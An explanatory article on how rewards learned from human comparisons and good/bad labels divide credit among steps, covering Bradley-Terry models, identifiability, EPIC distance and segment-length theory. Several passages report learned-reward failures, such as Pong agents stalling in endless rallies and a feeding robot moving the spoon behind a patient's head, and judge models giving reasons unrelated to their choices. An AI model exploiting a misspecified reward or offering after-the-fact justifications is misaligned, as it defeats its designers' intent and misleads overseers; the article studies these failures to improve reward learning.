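# Credit assignment for rewards learned from categorical human feedback

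## What is credit assignment when the feedback is a category?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error, using a number called the reward that scores what it does. Engineers can sometimes write the reward as a formula, such as one point for every game won. For many tasks nobody knows the formula, so the program has to learn a reward function from people's judgements. For example, to teach a robot arm to open a drawer, a person might watch two ten-second clips of the arm at work and say only that the first is better. If the arm picks a movement ten times a second, each clip contains a hundred steps. The learned reward function must give each step a number, but the person has supplied only one choice between two options. Credit assignment means deciding how much each step contributed to that choice.

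*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), groups learning a reward from people's preferences with learning one from demonstrations of the task or from a description of the goal. Preferences suit tasks that people can judge but cannot perform. For example, most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but few could steer a many-jointed robot through one.

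### Steps, segments and returns

At each step, the learning program, or agent, is in a *state* (for example, the positions of the arm and the drawer) and picks an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. A *segment* is a continuous part of a trajectory that receives its own label, so each ten-second clip is a segment.

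A reward function assigns a number, the *step reward*, to each pair of state and action. The *return* is the sum of the step rewards over a segment or trajectory. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the return with a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for a little less. The examples below leave it out.

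The same terms apply to language models. For models that reason in text, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or part of one. The trajectory is then the prompt and the whole answer.

### Kinds of label

Categorical feedback is a label from a small fixed set. The most common kind is the pairwise choice, such as "A is better than B". Many labelling interfaces also allow ties, and some have a button for pairs that the person cannot compare. A second kind, which Kaufmann and colleagues call critique, labels one item at a time, often as just good or bad. People can attach it to a single action, a segment or the outcome of a whole attempt. A rating level, such as 3 out of 5, also applies to one item. Rating levels are ordered, but the distance from 2 to 3 may not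 equal the distance from 4 to 5.

Unlike all of these, scalar feedback gives an amount of reward, such as 7.4 points for a clip. In reward sketching, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe, people draw a curve of the reward over time while they watch a recording.

A category leaves out how large the return was and where in the segment it arose. "A is better" is the correct label whether the two returns were 3 and 2 or 30 and 2. The label would also be the same whether the arm earned its 3 points evenly along the way or all at once when the drawer slid open. A scalar label for the whole clip adds only the size of the return, since a person who reports a return of 3 still has not said which steps earned it. The drawn curve provides both, but it requires much closer attention from the person.

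In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare clips instead of scoring them, partly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested whether leaving out the amounts made learning worse, by replacing the person with a program that knew the true reward and could report the exact total for each clip. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact totals, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari video games, where the experimenters had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, the two kinds of label gave different results, but neither was consistently better. Leaving out the amounts therefore did no clear harm in these tests, but both kinds of label also left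 out how much reward each step earned.

A drawback of comparisons is that each one carries little information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which reward models trained on comparisons assigned credit to features that happened to accompany good behaviour.

### From a label to a learned reward

The usual way of turning such labels into a reward function comes from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Research on learning from preferences began some years earlier, but their version scaled it up to deep neural networks. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) observes that most methods in the field still follow this approach closely and add ways to use fewer labels or improve policy training. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human judge with a vision-language model and still includes the same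 procedure among the options it tests.

The 2017 system first collected labels by showing a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The person chose one, called them equal, or said that they could not compare them, in which case the system dropped the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. The main experiments used 700 human labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

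Next, a neural network called the reward model predicts a step reward for every state and action in both clips, and the learner adds up the predictions to get each clip's return. The 2017 version used a plain sum with no discount, which assumes that the person doesn't care when in the clip something good happens. People may not judge clips by a sum at all, since they also respond to the state in which a clip ends, but most of the literature assumes they do, as *SP3O* (2026) notes.

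The Bradley-Terry model then converts the two returns into a probability. Write R(A) and R(B) for the predicted returns. The probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))].

With returns of 3 and 2, the probability that the person picks A under the model is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The formula depends only on the difference between the returns, so 103 and 102 also give 0.73, while a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

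Training compares this probability with the label using the cross-entropy loss, which for a single choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. If the person picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picked B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so its loss is the average of the two, about 0.81, and it falls only if the returns move closer together. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all labels.

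People also make mistakes, and a mistake on an easy pair would produce a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. This changes a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and keeps all predictions between 0.05 and 0.95.

Credit assignment happens here, but a single label contributes little to it. Suppose again that the returns are 3 and 2 and the person picks A. Differentiating the loss shows that it falls at a rate of 0.27 per unit of reward added to any step in A or removed from any step in B. Every step in the preferred clip therefore gets the same upward push, whether it shows the gripper closing on the handle or the arm hanging idle. Over many labels, idle steps will also turn up in rejected clips, where they get pushed down, so the pushes partly cancel. Steps in which the gripper closes on the handle will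 turn up mostly in preferred clips and keep their gains. The network also gives similar rewards to states it represents similarly, so each label affects steps that no person has judged. The basic recipe thus has no separate mechanism for dividing up a label. It relies on the variety of the clips and on how the network generalizes, and neither guarantees a correct division, since many different reward functions can fit the same labels.

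Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximize the learned reward. In the 2017 system, this training ran alongside the labelling, so people kept judging new clips from the current policy. When the experimenters used only labels from the start of training, some agents playing the video game Pong, for example, learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. These agents were optimizing a learned reward that captured only part of the true reward.

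### Credit in the reward model and credit in policy training

"Credit assignment" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, which is easy to confuse with the one used here. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) traces the older meaning to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described the difficulty of distributing credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. In that sense of the term, the rewards are given and the agent has to find out which of its actions produced them.

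In a small example from the survey, an agent moves through a few states and chooses between two actions in each. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches one particular square and 0 otherwise, and only its first choice determines whether it gets there. The reward function is simple and completely correct, but the agent still has to discover that only the first action mattered, even though the reward comes at the end.

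For the robot arm, credit assignment inside the reward model means identifying which steps the person's "better" was about, while credit assignment during policy training means identifying which movements led to the rewards that followed. If the arm hovers near the handle in most of the clips that people prefer, and the reward model learns to reward hovering, even a perfect training algorithm will produce an arm that hovers. If the reward model is instead perfect and gives one point when the drawer opens, the arm must still learn that the drawer opened because of the angle of its grip three seconds earlier. Better labels can correct the reward model without making this second problem any easier.

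Much recent work on language models concerns only the second. Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers, where a program, rather than a reward model, marks the final answer right or wrong. Zhang reports that one such model, DeepSeek-R1, writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from a mathematics competition, and every token receives the same mark. When the model acts over many turns, a wrong call to a software tool at turn 3 can receive the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Training on a reward model's scores has the same problem. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same prompt, then applies the result equally to every token. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from the objection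 that not every token deserves an equal share.

The two problems are connected in practice, because errors in how the reward model divides labels among steps affect any policy trained on those step rewards. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this effect in *PAWS*, using ten simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained a network on comparisons of segments, much as above, except that its step scores measured how good an action is relative to the alternatives in that state. They then trained some policies using each step's score, and others using the sum of the scores over a segment, which gave every action in the segment the same weight. With 500 comparisons, the policies trained on whole segments succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts, while those trained on individual steps succeeded in 67 or 63 per cent, depending on the type of network.

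The method that did not divide credit within a segment did better than the one that used the network's division. This is decent evidence that step scores learned from segment labels can be poor even when the totals are useful. But the clips came from four policies of different skill, so each clip was likely to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect individual scores to do better where segments mix good and bad actions. The labels also came from a simulated teacher, a program that stands in for the person.

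### Two ways to do better

There are two main approaches to improving on the basic method. The first keeps the labels as they are and uses an algorithm to infer which steps mattered. For language models, Hu and colleagues list several signals that researchers have tried: how much the reward model's score changes as the answer grows, a network's attention weights, and how sensitive the score is to each token.

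In the other family, the person supplies more structure. They can label shorter segments, use more rating levels, mark where a clip turns from good to bad, or give reasons for a verdict. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off in segment length. Longer segments give the person more context but leave more credit to assign, while shorter ones are easier to learn from but tedious to label. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of full trajectories in its experiments, even though this makes credit assignment harder, because the simulated labels then better match how people judge.

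Taken to its limit, the second approach would label single steps, leaving no credit to divide among them. Christiano and colleagues tried this on their simulated robots by comparing single frames instead of clips, and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips helped the reward model more per comparison, but less per frame. People also needed some time to understand what they were looking at, however short the clip was. The experimenters chose the shortest clip length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to length.

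## Why do many reward functions fit the same labels, and how is the right one recognised?

Labels can leave open how credit is divided between states, as a small example shows. A, B and C now stand for states instead of clips, and the reward depends only on the state. Clip 1 visits A and then B, and clip 2 visits C twice. C is already known to be worth 0. Many people compare the two clips, and 73 per cent choose clip 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that share means the returns differ by 1, so A and B together are worth 1.

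These answers do not show how much of that 1 belongs to A and how much to B. A could be worth 1 and B nothing, or the other way round, or each could be worth a half. Asking more people about the same two clips would only make the estimate of the total more precise. To separate the possibilities, someone has to compare different clips, such as one that visits A and then C with one that visits B and then C:

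| Rewards for A and B | Probability of choosing (A, B) over (C, C) | Probability of choosing (A, C) over (B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The division of reward between A and B matters when an agent can reach only one of them. With a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, it would go to A, and if the rewards were swapped it would go to B.

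### What comparisons can detect

The same reasoning applies to clips of any length. Each clip can be written as a list of how many times it visits A, B and C, which gives (1, 1, 0) for clip 1 and (0, 0, 2) for clip 2. A clip's return is the sum of each count times the reward for that state. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two returns, which is the same sum computed with the difference between the two lists, here (1, 1, −2). If A's reward goes up by 1 and B's goes down by 1, the difference in returns changes by 1 − 1 = 0, so no number of labels on this pair can reveal the change. For (A, C) against (B, C), the difference between the lists is (1, −1, 0). The same change to the rewards then changes the difference in returns by 2, which labels can reveal.

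Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing the clips can't reveal the constant. This is why the example had to fix C at 0. If every attempt at the task lasts equally long, the constant doesn't change which policy is best. But if the agent can end an attempt early, a bonus on every step encourages it to stall, and a penalty encourages it to finish quickly, even by crashing.

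Two well-chosen comparisons determine everything except this constant when there are three states, but a thousand states require at least 999 comparisons, none of which is a combination of the others. A robot has too many states to count, so in practice the learner always has to generalize from the states in the clips to the rest.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study the general problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They ask which reward functions a learner could still learn after unlimited data, and whether the differences between them matter for the intended use. If the aim is to find an optimal policy, the ambiguity is harmless as long as any two reward functions that produce the same labels also have the same optimal policies. A reward function that meets this condition is *identifiable* in the sense used here.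 In the example, comparing clips 1 and 2 does not make the reward identifiable, but adding the comparison of (A, C) with (B, C) does.

Some changes to a reward function never affect the optimal policy. The best-known kind is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′, where γ is the discount factor. For example, the potential might be 5 when the robot's gripper is near the drawer and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the arm gains 5 points whenever the gripper moves near the drawer and loses 5 whenever it moves away, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

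Whether comparing clips can reveal this change depends on where the clips start and end. Over any clip, the added points sum to the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. A state that ends the episode has potential 0 by definition, so the totals of all complete episodes from the same starting state change by the same amount, and comparing them cannot reveal the shaping. Comparing segments can, because a segment that starts far from the drawer and ends near it gains 5 points, while one that stays far away gains nothing. Segments therefore narrow down the reward function more than complete episodes do, but some of this extra information makes no difference to the optimal policy.

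Skalse and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on where an action leads. If an action leads to one of two outcomes by chance, moving reward from one to the other doesn't affect the agent as long as the average stays the same. If an outcome cannot occur, its reward can be any number. That number matters only if the reward function is used in an environment where the outcome does occur.

All these results assume that people judge a clip by its return. If they judge it by its segment regret (how far the behaviour falls short of optimal decisions), labels constrain the reward function differently.

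### The default division of credit

Suppose the only labels are those on clips 1 and 2. Training still settles on some values for A and B, and the loss determines which. Because the return is a plain sum, each label pushes every step in the preferred clip up and every step in the rejected clip down with the same strength, 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

Suppose the learner stores the rewards for A and B as two separate numbers that both start at 0. Every update changes them by the same amount, so they stay equal and end at 0.5 each. If they had started at 0.6 and 0, they would have ended at 0.8 and 0.2. The labels determine only the total, so the gap of 0.6 comes from the starting values.

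Steps can get different rewards when they appear in different combinations across clips. For example, if people also prefer (A, C) to (B, C), training raises A's reward and lowers B's. The model's own bias can also separate them, since a neural network gives similar rewards to states that it represents similarly. If its representation of A is close to that of C, it can hardly raise A's reward without raising C's, which counts against clip 1. Most of the required difference must then come from B, although nobody has judged B better than A.

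Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of this default. They trained the basic reward model on simulated robot-arm tasks, using only 100 or 200 comparisons. In a task where the arm closes a box, the learned rewards were almost flat within each segment and differed greatly from the true rewards. In another, where the arm unplugs a peg, over 40 per cent of steps had a true reward below 0.05, while most learned rewards lay around 0.4 to 0.5. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 4.46 for the basic model and 0.48 for the paper's own method, which uses a demonstration to weight the steps. The distributions do not show whether the right steps got the high rewards, but the nearly flat rewards in the box task suggest that the basic model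 barely distinguished between steps when assigning credit. More labels might have produced more varied rewards.

Flat rewards can fit the labels very well. In a clip of a hundred steps, an extra 0.04 per step raises the return by 4, which is enough for the model to predict the label with 98 per cent confidence. This explains the flatness better than Gao and colleagues' claim that the loss stops widening the gap between two clips' returns once the preferred clip has the higher one. The gradient on that gap has size 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the label. It is 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.27 when the preferred clip leads by 1, and 0.018 when it leads by 4, so it shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. A larger gradient would not help much, because it would still be the same for every step in the clip.

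### Keeping track of what is still unknown

A learner can keep a probability distribution over many reward functions instead of settling on one. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that does this. The algorithm describes each trajectory by its visit counts, as above, and treats a label as a noisy measurement of the difference in return between two trajectories. This replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line, so the algorithm can update its distribution by linear regression.

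In the example, suppose that before any labels the rewards for A and B each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One person then prefers clip 1, and the algorithm records this as a measurement of 1 for A + B, with a noise variance of 1. (Novoseller and colleagues code labels as ½ and −½ and widen the distribution by a further factor, but the principle is the same.) Write x = (1, 1) for the difference in visits to A and B, and y = 1 for the label. The regression formulas are

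M = I + xxᵀ, mean = M⁻¹xy, covariance = M⁻¹.

Here M is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the mean is (1/3, 1/3). Each reward now has a variance of 2/3, and the covariance between them is −1/3.

The best estimate still divides the credit equally between A and B, but the distribution also shows how little evidence supports that division. The label reduced the variance of A + B from 2 to 2/3 but left the variance of A − B at 2. If the person then prefers (A, C) to (B, C), the estimate of (A, B) moves to (2/3, 0), and the variance of A − B also falls to 2/3.

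The algorithm uses this uncertainty to decide what to try next. In each round, it draws two reward functions from the distribution, finds the best policy for each and runs both policies. The person then compares the results. As long as A − B is uncertain, one draw will often give A the higher reward and the other will give it to B. The two policies then go to different places, and comparing them helps to estimate A − B. The algorithm also has to learn how actions change the state, which is easier because it can observe this directly.

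Novoseller and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the policies chosen in this way converge to the optimal policy. They also bounded the *cumulative regret*, the total return lost during learning compared with following the best policy. With S states, K actions and T steps of experience, the regret eventually grows no faster than S√(2KT log K), so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. They also argue that the sampled rewards converge to the true ones. When trajectories have equal length, this can hold only up to changes that don't affect comparisons, such as adding a constant to the reward at every step.

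In experiments with a simulated teacher, the algorithm did nearly as well as one given the true reward at every step, but the environments had at most 100 states. A list of visit counts is impractical for a robot whose input is camera images. The proof also relies on the straight-line model of how people choose.

### Choosing comparisons that separate the candidates

Dueling Posterior Sampling chooses comparisons partly at random. A learner can instead search for the comparison that would reduce its uncertainty most. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as delivery route length and the distance travelled on grass or asphalt. The method maintains a distribution over the weights, draws many sets of weights from it, selects those that differ most from one another, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then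 shows the person the pair of trajectories whose comparison is expected to be most informative. In the example above, one set of weights would favour A and another B, so the method would have people compare a visit to A with a visit to B.

Sometimes the environment makes such a question impossible, because every route through A also leads through B and no pair of routes can separate them. CRED therefore also varies the simulated environment, for instance by moving the objects on a table or replacing grass with gravel, to find a version in which the candidate reward functions lead to clearly different behaviour.

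Tung and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and the learned rewards. With simulated users, CRED reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying a cup across a cluttered table and 0.906 for choosing a delivery route. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions on the first task and 10 on the second. A method that always generated clips from its current best estimate of the reward levelled off at around 0.6, partly because its questions could cover only the environment it was in. Removing either part of CRED lowered accuracy or slowed learning.

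In a further test of CRED, 25 people answered six questions per task for each method. The experimenters told them which behaviour to prefer, so that there was a true reward to compare with the learned ones. CRED's median correlation with the true reward was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the delivery task, compared with 0.51 and 0.38 for the best-guess method. Random clips in random environments gave 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference from CRED on the table task was not statistically significant.

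These results are impressive for so few labels, but the problem was much easier than usual. The learner only had to find a handful of weights for features that the designers had already chosen. A neural network that learns from raw states has far more ways to divide the credit, and finding the best trajectory for each candidate reward function would take much more computation.

### Testing a learned reward on new labels

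The easiest way to test a learned reward is to set some labels aside and check how many it predicts correctly. Researchers can do this with real people because they don't need to know the true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues study, is a version of this test. Ignoring ties, it is the number of comparisons on which the reward function agrees with the person minus the number on which it disagrees, divided by the total. A reward function that agrees on 90 of 100 comparisons scores 0.8.

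Some evidence suggests that this kind of agreement is useful. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the weights of a reward function for a simulated lunar lander by hand, and showed the coefficient to six of them. Policies trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. But the groups were very small, and the reward had only eight weights.

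With a more flexible reward function, high agreement can go together with terrible behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, with labels from a simulated teacher, and then trained policies on the learned rewards:

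| Task | New labels predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward depended on how far the spoon had moved in the direction of the mouth, which is equivalent only while the spoon stays in front. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the trained robot folded its arm and spun.

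This is the A and B problem on a larger scale. The clips contained almost no states behind the head, so the labels hardly constrained the learned rewards there. The test labels came from the same kind of clips, so they could not reveal the error. Policy training then searched for the highest learned reward and found it in the states that the labels hardly constrained.

Tien and colleagues also ruled out failed policy training as the cause of the policy's poor behaviour. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored an average of 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4 under it, so training had succeeded in maximizing the wrong reward.

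Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. When the experimenters removed features that did not affect the true reward, such as joint angles in the reaching task, the policies improved drastically. In some experiments, a reward model that predicted new labels better led to a worse policy. Noisy labels and missing state information also increased the errors. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure reward confusion.

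### Testing a learned reward by training a policy

Tien and colleagues found the errors by training a policy on the learned reward and scoring its behaviour with the true reward. This test can miss errors, because a policy can behave well even when the learned reward is wrong. It still seems like the most relevant test, since good behaviour is usually the point of learning a reward.

In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, a trivial reward function can be enough to produce a good policy. Shin (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, examined datasets that researchers commonly use to compare methods and found this on many of them. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), describes replacing every reward with zero or a constant. The resulting policies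 did about as well as those trained on the true rewards, or better.

A likely reason is that offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour. If the recordings mostly show competent behaviour, the policy will be competent whatever the reward is. The same research found that the reward mattered more when the recordings were varied or came from several tasks. Researchers can check for this problem by also training a policy on a constant reward, and then use only the datasets on which that policy fails.

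Gao and colleagues avoided the most popular collection of such datasets for this reason, but success rates on their tasks were also hard to interpret. With 100 labels, the basic method succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts at pulling a lever and under 2 per cent at closing a box. Without results for a constant reward to compare with, the 98 per cent does not show that the learned reward for pulling the lever was accurate.

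### Comparing step rewards directly

When researchers know the true step reward, as in simulations, they can compare it with the learned one without training a policy. Doubling all rewards or adding potential shaping changes the numbers but not the optimal policy, so comparing the raw numbers would be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such changes.

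EPIC first converts each reward function r to a standard form C(r). *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses the distance during training, writes this as

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, U, S′) − r(s, U, S′) − γr(S, U, S′)].

S and S′ are randomly drawn states, U is a randomly drawn action, and E is the average over these draws. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps, and the distance is √[(1 − ρ)/2]. It is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) shows that scaling both standard forms to the same size and then measuring how far apart they are gives the same distance.

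If the reward depends only on the state a step leads to, the added terms sum to a constant, so the distance depends only on the correlation between the two unmodified reward functions. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplification for tasks in which the reward depends on reaching a goal.

EPIC also works for the example with A, B and C. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and the sample contains each state equally often. The learned rewards 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a correlation of 0.5 with the true ones, which gives a distance of 0.5. The learned rewards 0, 1 and 0 have a correlation of −0.5, which gives a distance of 0.87. Both learned reward functions predict the original label as well as the true one does, but their EPIC distances from it are well above zero and differ from each other.

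*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* also proves that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimizing the learned reward. In its experiments, the distance predicted how well policies would perform, even in environments not used to learn the reward. However, the result depends on which steps are sampled. EPIC draws the states before and after a step independently, so the sample can include impossible steps. In the feeding task, a sample with few states behind the patient's head could also miss most of the error.

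### When nobody knows the true reward

Most tasks that people care about have no true step reward to compare with the learned one. The closest substitute is to ask people to judge individual steps and check whether the learned rewards agree. For example, a mathematician could mark the wrong lines in a proof, and an accurate reward model should give those lines low scores. This tests the division of credit directly, but it is slow and expensive, and the people marking the steps can make mistakes.

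Some language models used as judges write down their reasons before choosing the better of two answers, so their reasons can be tested too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared such reasons with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into points, such as "answer A exceeds the length limit", and had another language model count how many of these the judge had also made. They call the average share of points that the judge matched *rationale consistency*.

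Among the 19 models tested, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. In one case, a user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly chose the second of two answers. o3 noticed that the first answer was too long and never named the product, and it made three of the experts' four points. o3-mini made none of the four, and instead praised the second answer's emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as within the limit. Even the best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

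A model's stated reasons may not be what led to its choice, so these scores need some caution. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models justified a biased decision after the fact. Still, the test revealed a change that the share of correct choices did not. When they trained a model only on whether it picked the right answer, it chose correctly more often, but its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent.

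## Do shorter segments help when each label is only good or bad?

When a person calls ten seconds of a robot arm's behaviour "bad", the learner has to divide that label among a hundred steps. If the person labels each second separately, each label covers only ten steps. Shorter segments therefore seem likely to improve credit assignment, although they require more labels. How much they help depends on the kind of label.

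Research on this question grew out of theory about learning from one label per episode, where an episode is a complete attempt at the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) builds on two papers from 2021. Yonathan Efroni and colleagues gave the learner the total reward of each episode and proved bounds on its cumulative regret. Niladri Chatterji and colleagues gave the learner only a good or bad label for each episode, and its goal was to receive "good" as often as possible.

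That goal can favour gambles that lower the expected return. Suppose the probability of "good" is the logistic function of the return, and late in the episode the agent can take a gamble that adds 3 points or subtracts 4 with equal probability. The gamble loses half a point on average. If the return so far is 5, gambling lowers the chance of "good" from 99 to 87 per cent. If it is −5, gambling raises the chance from 0.7 to 6 per cent. The best policy therefore depends on the return so far, much as a football team takes more risks when it is losing, and such policies are harder to compute. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by using the labels only to estimate the reward function, so their learner still aims for the highest expected return.

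### Cutting an episode into segments

In their model, an episode has H steps and consists of m segments of equal length. Each step reward lies between −r_max and r_max. After each segment, the learner receives one of two kinds of label, depending on the setting:

- A binary label is "good" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−R)), where R is the segment's return, and "bad" otherwise.
- A sum label is R plus random noise, to which every step in the segment contributes.

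With m = 1 there is one label per episode, and with m = H there is one per step. In both settings, the learner observes the states the agent visited and the actions it took.

The model for binary labels uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model, but applies it to the return of one segment instead of the difference between the returns of two. Binary labels can therefore reveal a constant added to every step reward, which comparisons of equally long segments cannot.

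The algorithm for binary labels, SegBiTS, resembles Dueling Posterior Sampling. Before each episode, it uses logistic regression on the visit counts to estimate a reward for every state-action pair from all the labels so far. It then adds random noise to these rewards, with more noise where it has less evidence, and follows the best policy for the noisy rewards. The noise makes the agent try behaviour that might be good.

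Du and colleagues proved that the cumulative regret of SegBiTS stays below a bound that contains the factor exp(H r_max / 2m). They also proved that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. With S states, K actions and enough episodes N, there are environments in which any algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

exp((½ − c) H r_max / m) × √(SKmN),

where c can be any small positive number. For episodes of 100 steps with r_max = 0.5, the factor in the upper bound is about 7 × 10¹⁰ with one segment, 12 with ten, 3.5 with twenty and 1.3 with a hundred. (The discussion of the experiments in the paper gives larger exponents because it leaves out r_max.)

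With sum labels, the number of segments, m, hardly matters. The main term of the upper bound grows like SK√(HN) and the lower bound like √(SKHN), and m appears only in a logarithm in the upper bound. Both conclusions also hold when the learner must learn how actions change the state, although this adds terms to the regret.

### Why binary labels need short segments

The exponential factor comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A small change in a segment's return changes the probability of "good" by that amount times the slope of the curve. The curve is steepest at a return of 0, where its slope is 0.25, and the slope shrinks exponentially as the return moves away from 0 in either direction.

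A policy that earns the maximum of 0.5 at each of 100 steps has a total return of 50. A person labelling the whole episode would practically always call it "good". They would also practically always give that label to a slightly worse policy with a return of 49, so the labels cannot be used to tell which policy is better. If the episode is cut into 20 segments, each has a return of only 2.5. At that return, about 8 per cent of labels are still "bad", and this share rises if the policy gets worse.

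The table shows the slope for different numbers of segments. Its last two columns show how much data the learner would need to estimate the policy's total return with a standard error of 1 point, if it knew that all segments had the same return.

| Segments per episode | Return of each | Chance of "good" | Slope | Episodes needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²¹ |
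| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.070 | 285 | 5,700 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 254 | 12,700 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 426 | 42,600 |

These figures follow from the standard error of a logistic estimate. After n episodes the learner has nm labels, so the standard error for one segment's return is 1 / √(nm × slope). The total return is m times one segment's return, so its standard error is m times as large. This error falls to 1 after m / slope episodes, or m² / slope labels.

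Cutting the episode into a few segments greatly reduces the number of episodes needed. Beyond about 30 segments, that number rises again, because the slope increases too slowly to make up for the growing number of uncertain estimates the learner has to add up. The lower bound on regret behaves similarly because it contains √m as well as the exponential factor. If c is close to 0, the bound is lowest at 50 segments and slightly higher at 100.

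The lower bound also applies only after a certain number of episodes, and with one segment that number exceeds 10²¹ in an environment with 9 states and 5 actions. When returns lie between −50 and 50, an agent can't lose more than 100 points per episode, so in practice nobody would see regret grow by a factor of 7 × 10¹⁰. The agent would instead learn almost nothing in the time available.

### Why sums work as well with long segments

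Suppose each step adds noise with a variance of 1 to a sum label. The sum for a 100-step episode has a noise variance of 100. If the learner gets a sum for each of ten equal segments, each sum has a noise variance of 10, but their total still has a variance of 100. Estimating the policy's total return with a standard error of 1 therefore takes 100 episodes, however many segments there are.

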